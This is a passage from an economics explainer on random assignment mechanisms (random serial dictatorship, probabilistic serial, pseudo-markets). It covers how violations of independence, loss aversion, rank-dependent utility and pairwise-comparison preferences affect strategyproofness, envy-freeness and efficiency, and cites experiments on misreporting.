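Many people take the safer option in the first choice and the riskier one in the second, which violates independence. The two options in the first choice share an 89% chance of $1 million, and the two in the second share an 89% chance of nothing. Without the shared part, both choices are the same: an 11% chance of $1 million, or a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing.

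We can replace the three amounts with objects a, b and c, from best to worst. In both choices, an agent with middle value t prefers the safer option when t is above 10/11, so no single t fits an agent who chooses the safer option in one and the riskier option in the other. An organizer would infer that such an agent's t is above 10/11 from the choice that offers b for certain, but below 10/11 from the choice between small chances.

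Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, examined 81 experiments from 29 studies and called the paradox fragile. It tends to appear when the payoffs are large and hypothetical and the middle outcome is close to the best one, and it tends to reverse in some other designs.

Transitivity also has critics. Becker and colleagues quote the decision theorist Peter Fishburn, who wrote in 1991 that he had long ago stopped understanding why transitivity should be "a cornerstone of normative decision theory".

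### Guarantees that need only stochastic dominance

In both Allais choices, the riskier option has a higher chance of the best outcome but also a higher chance of the worst, so neither option dominates the other. Someone can therefore make the usual choices and still prefer a dominating lottery whenever there is one.

Under an sd-strategyproof rule, such a person still can't gain by lying, because the truthful lottery dominates the lottery from any lie. Similarly, under an sd-envy-free matrix, they envy no one, because their own lottery dominates everyone else's. Neither argument needs independence or transitivity, because each involves only a direct comparison of two lotteries. Heo and colleagues make the same point about unambiguous efficiency, which rules out improvements for any preferences that respect stochastic dominance, whether or not a utility function describes them.

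Guarantees for one utility function are less secure. Under PS, agent 3, who ranks the objects b, a, c, gains by lying only if their t is above 3/4. The truthful lottery and the lottery from lying share a 1/2 chance of b and a 1/6 chance of c. An organizer could therefore simplify the comparison by asking agent 3 whether they prefer a 3/4 chance of b, with c otherwise, to getting a for certain. If agent 3 prefers the gamble and satisfies independence, they can safely tell the truth, but if they violate independence, they might prefer the gamble on its own and still prefer the lottery from lying once the shared part is added back.

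The pseudo-market has the same weakness. If agent 2 reports a t of 0.64, it should be indifferent among all three agents' lotteries. But if no single t fits agent 2's choices, it may strictly prefer one of the other two agents' lotteries to its own.

### Loss aversion and dominated lotteries

Even the sd versions assume that agents like a dominating lottery at least as much as the one it dominates. In Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin's theory of expectations-based loss aversion, agents may prefer the dominated lottery, because they compare what they get with what they expected and a loss hurts them more than an equal gain pleases them.

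*Loss aversion in strategy-proof school-choice mechanisms* (Meisner and von Wangenheim, 2022) applies the theory to agents who submit rankings. An agent's report determines their lottery, and they judge the object they get against what that lottery led them to expect. If it is worth x more than another object they might have got, they feel a gain of ηx. If it is worth x less, they feel a loss of ηλx, where λ is above 1. For any two objects, the gain and the loss are equally likely, so on average the comparison lowers the agent's utility by η(λ − 1)x times the product of the two objects' probabilities.

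Write Λ for η(λ − 1). If an agent gets their first, second and last choices with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, and values them at 1, t and 0, their lottery is worth

p₁ + p₂t − Λ[p₁p₂(1 − t) + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃t].

(Here t measures how much the agent values the second choice when nothing is uncertain.)

In our example, agent 1 ranks the objects a, c, b and has an even chance of a or c under both RSD and PS. If agent 1 lists c first, all three agents have different first choices, so agent 1 gets c for certain. The truth is worth (1 + t)/2 − Λ(1 − t)/4 and the lie is worth t, so the truth is ahead by

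(1 − t)(2 − Λ)/4.

When Λ is above 2, agent 1 prefers lying for every t, although the truthful lottery dominates the one from lying. Agent 1 avoids the disappointment of missing object a by giving up on it.

More generally, suppose an agent who reports truthfully gets their first choice with probability p and their second otherwise, while an agent who lies gets their second choice for certain. The agent prefers to lie when p is below 1 − 1/Λ, so agents with little chance of getting their favorite are the most likely to give up on it. When Λ is at most 1, agents never prefer a dominated lottery, and RSD remains strategyproof for them. If η = 1, Λ is at most 1 when losses count at most twice as much as gains. Meisner and von Wangenheim cite a review of more than 600 estimates of loss aversion, about 38% of which were above that level.

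Envy can arise in the same way. Suppose two agents rank the objects a, b, c and a third ranks c first. RSD and PS both give each of the first two agents a or b with probability 1/2 each, and give the third c. The matrix is sd-envy-free. But if the first agent's t is 0.1 and their Λ is 3, their own lottery is worth 0.55 − 0.675 = −0.125, while c for certain is worth 0, so they envy the third agent even though they rank c last.

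### Misreporting in experiments and real markets

In an experiment on RSD published in 2017, Shengwu Li had groups of four people rank four money prizes worth between $0 and $1.25. Before ranking the prizes, each person saw a priority score from 1 to 10, and people with higher scores chose earlier. Of the submitted lists, 29% were not truthful, meaning that they did not rank the prizes by value. The share of truthful lists was 91% among people with the highest score and 61% among people with the lowest. Of the lists from people with the lowest score, 18% ranked the prizes in exactly the reverse order.

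Meisner and von Wangenheim show that loss aversion can make only certain lies strictly optimal. In these lies, people reverse the order of the objects they prefer to the one they list first, and keep the true order of the rest. Only 8 of the 24 possible rankings of four objects fit this pattern, including the truthful one. In Li's data, 87.5% of all lists fit it. About 57% of the untruthful lists fit it, compared with the 30% we would expect if people had picked untruthful lists at random.

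Dreyfuss, Heffetz and Rabin (2019), in *Expectations-Based Loss Aversion May Help Explain Seemingly Dominated Choices in Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, fitted a related model to the same data. They estimated λ at 2.0, with a standard error of 0.2, and the observed choices were over ten million times likelier under this model than under one without loss aversion. In a one-shot version with stakes 12 times as high, the estimate was 2.2. (Their model treats gains and losses somewhat differently, so these figures don't convert directly into Λ.)

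People also misreport when much more is at stake. Many school systems use deferred acceptance, a strategyproof mechanism that reduces to RSD when all schools rank students in the same random order. *The limits of incentives in economic matching procedures* found that applicants to psychology programs in Israel often ranked a place without funding above the same place with funding, although the funding came with no conditions. Dreyfuss, Heffetz and Rabin report that in studies from Israel, Hungary and Australia, 19% to 35% of applicants who listed a program that offered funding made such a choice. In Hungary, 12% to 19% of these choices cost the applicant money, an average of $3,000 to $3,500 each. Weaker applicants made these choices more often, as loss aversion predicts, but they may also misunderstand the mechanism more often or take less care over choices that seldom matter.

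Two later experiments tried to separate these explanations. In *Deferred Acceptance with News Utility* (2022), Dreyfuss, Glicksohn and colleagues had 500 people apply to five simulated schools worth different amounts of money. Some submitted a list of schools or applied to them one at a time. Others received offers one at a time and chose which to keep. The theory predicts that loss aversion will not distort these choices about offers.

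| Chance of getting into the best schools | Misreports under the three other procedures | Misreports when deciding on offers one at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 33–48% | 19% |
| Medium | 30–37% | 16% |
| High | 19–22% | 16% |

Misreporting rose with competition only where the model predicted it would. But 16% to 22% of behavior was untruthful even where the model predicted truthful reporting, so loss aversion can't explain all of the misreporting.

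Chen, Katuščák and colleagues (2025), in *Does disappointment aversion explain non-truthful reporting in strategy-proof mechanisms?*, used a much simpler task. People ranked two positions, worth €10 and €4, and received the available position they had ranked higher. Both positions were available 10% of the time. In one version, only the €10 position was available 40% of the time and only the €4 position 50% of the time. In the other, these chances were 5% and 85%. Ranking the €4 position first is better when Λ is greater than 1 divided by the difference between these two chances, so the threshold is 10 in the first version and 1.25 in the second.

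Only 3.8% of people reversed the ranking in the first version and 7.5% in the second. The difference of 3.7 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval from −0.7 to 8.2. Misreporting rates in earlier experiments were between 14% and 75%, so Chen and colleagues conclude that loss aversion plays a minor part. They suspect that people in more complex experiments confuse the mechanism with one like the Boston mechanism, where listing an easier school first can help. This confusion would also make misreporting rise with competition, but it is less clear why the rise should disappear when people decide on offers one at a time.

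An organizer can reduce the problem without knowing its cause by having agents under RSD pick in person when their turn comes. Each agent then chooses from the remaining objects and faces no lottery. Meisner and von Wangenheim report that when Li's participants submitted lists, 36% of games failed to reach the outcome that truthful reports would have produced, compared with 7% when they picked in turn.

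### When the ranking itself changes the value

Another possibility is that people enjoy getting something they ranked highly. Kloosterman and Troyan (2023) model this in *Rankings-Dependent Preferences* by adding to each object's value a bonus that depends on its reported rank. School administrators had told them that parents just don't like getting a school low on their list.

In our example, suppose the bonus is r for receiving the reported first choice and zero otherwise. If agent 1 tells the truth, their expected value is (1 + r + t)/2. If they list c first, they get c for certain and value it at t + r. Lying is better when r > 1 − t, so even a small bonus is enough if agent 1 likes a and c almost equally. *Report-Dependent Utility and Strategy-Proofness* finds in a similar model that misreports can persist however small this component of utility is. The sd definitions can't cover such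 agents because they can value the same lottery differently depending on which report led to it.

Kloosterman and Troyan tested the idea with real goods, including a backpack, a water bottle and a package of pens. They measured how much participants would pay for each good before the assignment, and how much they would pay afterward for the good they received. Under RSD, participants who got their top-ranked good valued it on average $2.87 more than before, and those who got their fifth-ranked good valued it $0.69 less. Under the Boston mechanism, the increase for the top-ranked good was only about $0.60, and the average change did not clearly decline with rank, so the evidence is mixed.

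### Utilities for pairs of objects

Skew-symmetric bilinear (SSB) utility, which Fishburn introduced in 1982, assigns a number to each pair of objects, whereas expected utility assigns one to each object. The number φ(x, y) measures how strongly the agent prefers x to y, so φ(y, x) = −φ(x, y). To compare two lotteries, we draw x from the first and y from the second independently, and take the expected value of φ(x, y). The agent prefers the first lottery if this value is positive.

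With three objects, an agent has three such numbers: φ(a, b), φ(b, c) and φ(a, c). If the third is the sum of the other two, the agent has expected utility preferences, with φ(x, y) = u(x) − u(y). Otherwise, the agent can violate independence.

For example, let φ(a, b) = 0.05, φ(b, c) = 0.6 and φ(a, c) = 1. In the first Allais choice, the average for the safer option against the riskier one is

0.01 × 0.6 − 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.001,

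so the agent chooses the safer option. In the second choice it is

0.11 × 0.90 × 0.6 − 0.10 × 0.11 × 0.05 − 0.10 × 0.89 × 1 ≈ −0.03,

so they choose the riskier one. This agent particularly dislikes getting c when they could have had a, and that comparison arises only in the second choice.

### The pairwise comparison rule

The pairwise comparison rule, which needs only the agent's ranking of the objects, is the special case where φ(x, y) is 1 whenever the agent ranks x above y. Under this rule, the agent prefers the lottery more likely to give the better object when we draw one object from each independently.

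Agent 2's RSD lottery over a, b and c is (1/2, 1/6, 1/3), and agent 3's is (0, 5/6, 1/6).

| Result of the two draws, by agent 2's ranking | How it happens | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 2's object is better | a against anything, or b against c | 18/36 + 1/36 = 19/36 |
| Agent 3's object is better | b against c | 10/36 |
| The objects are the same | b against b, or c against c | 7/36 |

By this rule, agent 2 doesn't envy agent 3. If agent 2 maximized expected utility, they would envy agent 3 if agent 2's t were above 3/4, but the pairwise comparison rule doesn't depend on how much better one object is than another. The rule also removes agent 3's reason to lie under PS, since the truthful lottery gives the better object with probability 9/24 and the lottery from lying does so with probability 5/24.

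The rule never contradicts stochastic dominance. Sd-envy-freeness therefore implies envy-freeness under pairwise comparison, which in turn implies weak sd-envy-freeness.

With four or more objects, the rule can produce cycles. Suppose an agent ranks the objects a, b, c, d and compares these lotteries:

- K: a 40% chance of a and a 60% chance of c.
- L: b for certain.
- M: a 60% chance of a and a 40% chance of d.

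L beats K by 60% to 40%, and M beats L by the same margin. But K beats M by 40% to 36%, because K gives a better outcome whenever M gives d.

The rule also describes the usual Allais choices poorly, since it favors the riskier option both times. It appeals to an organizer who wants to compare any two lotteries from a ranking alone.

### Envy-freeness and efficiency without expected utility

The pseudo-market is envy-free even without expected utility, as long as market-clearing prices exist. Becker and colleagues prove that such prices exist whenever preferences are continuous and convex. Convexity means that if two lotteries are both better than a third, any mixture of them is also better than the third, and the same holds with "at least as good as" in place of "better than".

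The earlier argument about costs also shows that the result is weakly efficient, meaning that no other matrix makes every agent strictly better off.

Full efficiency, where no one can gain without someone else losing, is sometimes impossible to combine with envy-freeness. In Becker and colleagues' example, agents 1 and 2 use pairwise comparison and rank the objects a, b, c. Agent 3 prefers b to a and a to c, with equal strength, but is indifferent between b and c. This intransitive pattern makes agent 3 indifferent between an even chance of b or c and every other lottery. Consider two matrices:

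| Agent | First matrix: a, b, c | Second matrix: a, b, c |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| 2 | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| 3 | 0, 1/2, 1/2 | 0, 0, 1 |

The first matrix is envy-free, but agents 1 and 2 prefer the second and agent 3 is indifferent between them. Under the second, however, agent 3 envies the others. Becker and colleagues show that agents 1 and 2 like the first matrix at least as much as any envy-free matrix, and agent 3 is always indifferent between the two. So either the first matrix improves on a given envy-free matrix, or agents 1 and 2 are both indifferent between them. If they are indifferent, agent 3 must have an even chance of b or c in the given matrix, and the second matrix improves on it.

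There are two ways to avoid this problem for SSB preferences. An efficient and envy-free matrix always exists if each agent's best lotteries are strictly better than all the others. This condition holds whenever each agent's ranking of the objects themselves is transitive. Without it, for any positive limit the organizer chooses, there is still an efficient matrix in which envy, measured by φ, is below that limit.

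Every agent in the assignment problem has a transitive ranking, so a pseudo-market that applies pairwise comparison to those rankings is efficient and envy-free when lotteries are judged by pairwise comparison. In our example, with a budget of 1, the prices are 2 for a, 1 for b and 0 for c. Agents 1 and 2 each get an even chance of a or c, and agent 3 gets b for certain. The standard pseudo-market gives the same matrix when agent 2 reports a t of 1/2. By pairwise comparison, agent 2 is indifferent between their own lottery and b. But if agent 2 maximizes expected utility, they envy agent 3 whenever their true t is above 1/2, a lower threshold than the 3/4 under RSD.

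### PS and RSD under pairwise comparison

Under pairwise comparison, PS is envy-free because it is sd-envy-free, but it can be inefficient. Suppose agents 1, 2 and 3 rank the objects a, b, c, d, and agent 4 ranks them b, a, c, d.

| Agents | PS: a, b, c, d | Alternative: a, b, c, d |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 1/3, 1/6, 1/4, 1/4 | 1/3, 1/8, 1/3, 5/24 |
| 4 | 0, 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 0, 5/8, 0, 3/8 |

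All four agents prefer the alternative by pairwise comparison. It gives agent 4, for instance, a better object than PS does with probability 10/32 and a worse one with probability 9/32. This doesn't contradict the sd-efficiency of PS, because the alternative also gives agent 4 a higher chance of d and so doesn't dominate agent 4's PS lottery. With utilities of 3, 2, 1 and 0, agent 4 gains 1/8 and the other three are indifferent, so PS is inefficient for those utilities too.

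Such cases are common. Becker and colleagues cite simulations in which more than a quarter of profiles with four agents, and over 90% of those with seven, had an alternative that everyone preferred. RSD failed even more often.

RSD can also produce envy under pairwise comparison, but their example needs seven agents. Agent 1 ranks a first and b second, agent 2 ranks b first and a second, and the other five rank a first and b last. Agent 1 has a 1/6 chance of a and a 5/14 chance of b, while agent 2 has a 9/14 chance of b. Agent 1 prefers agent 2's lottery by a margin of only 1/1764.

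Another mechanism selects a popular random assignment, one that no other random assignment would beat in an expected majority vote among the agents. Such an assignment is always efficient under pairwise comparison, but some agents can still envy others.

| Mechanism | Efficient under pairwise comparison | Envy-free under pairwise comparison |
|---|---|---|
| RSD | Can fail with four or more agents | Can fail with seven or more agents |
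| PS | Can fail with four or more agents | Always |
| Popular random assignment | Always | Can fail with five or more agents |
| Pseudo-market using pairwise comparison | Always | Always |

RSD remains strategyproof under pairwise comparison because it is sd-strategyproof. Becker and colleagues conjecture that no mechanism satisfies equal treatment of equals while being both efficient and strategyproof under pairwise comparison.
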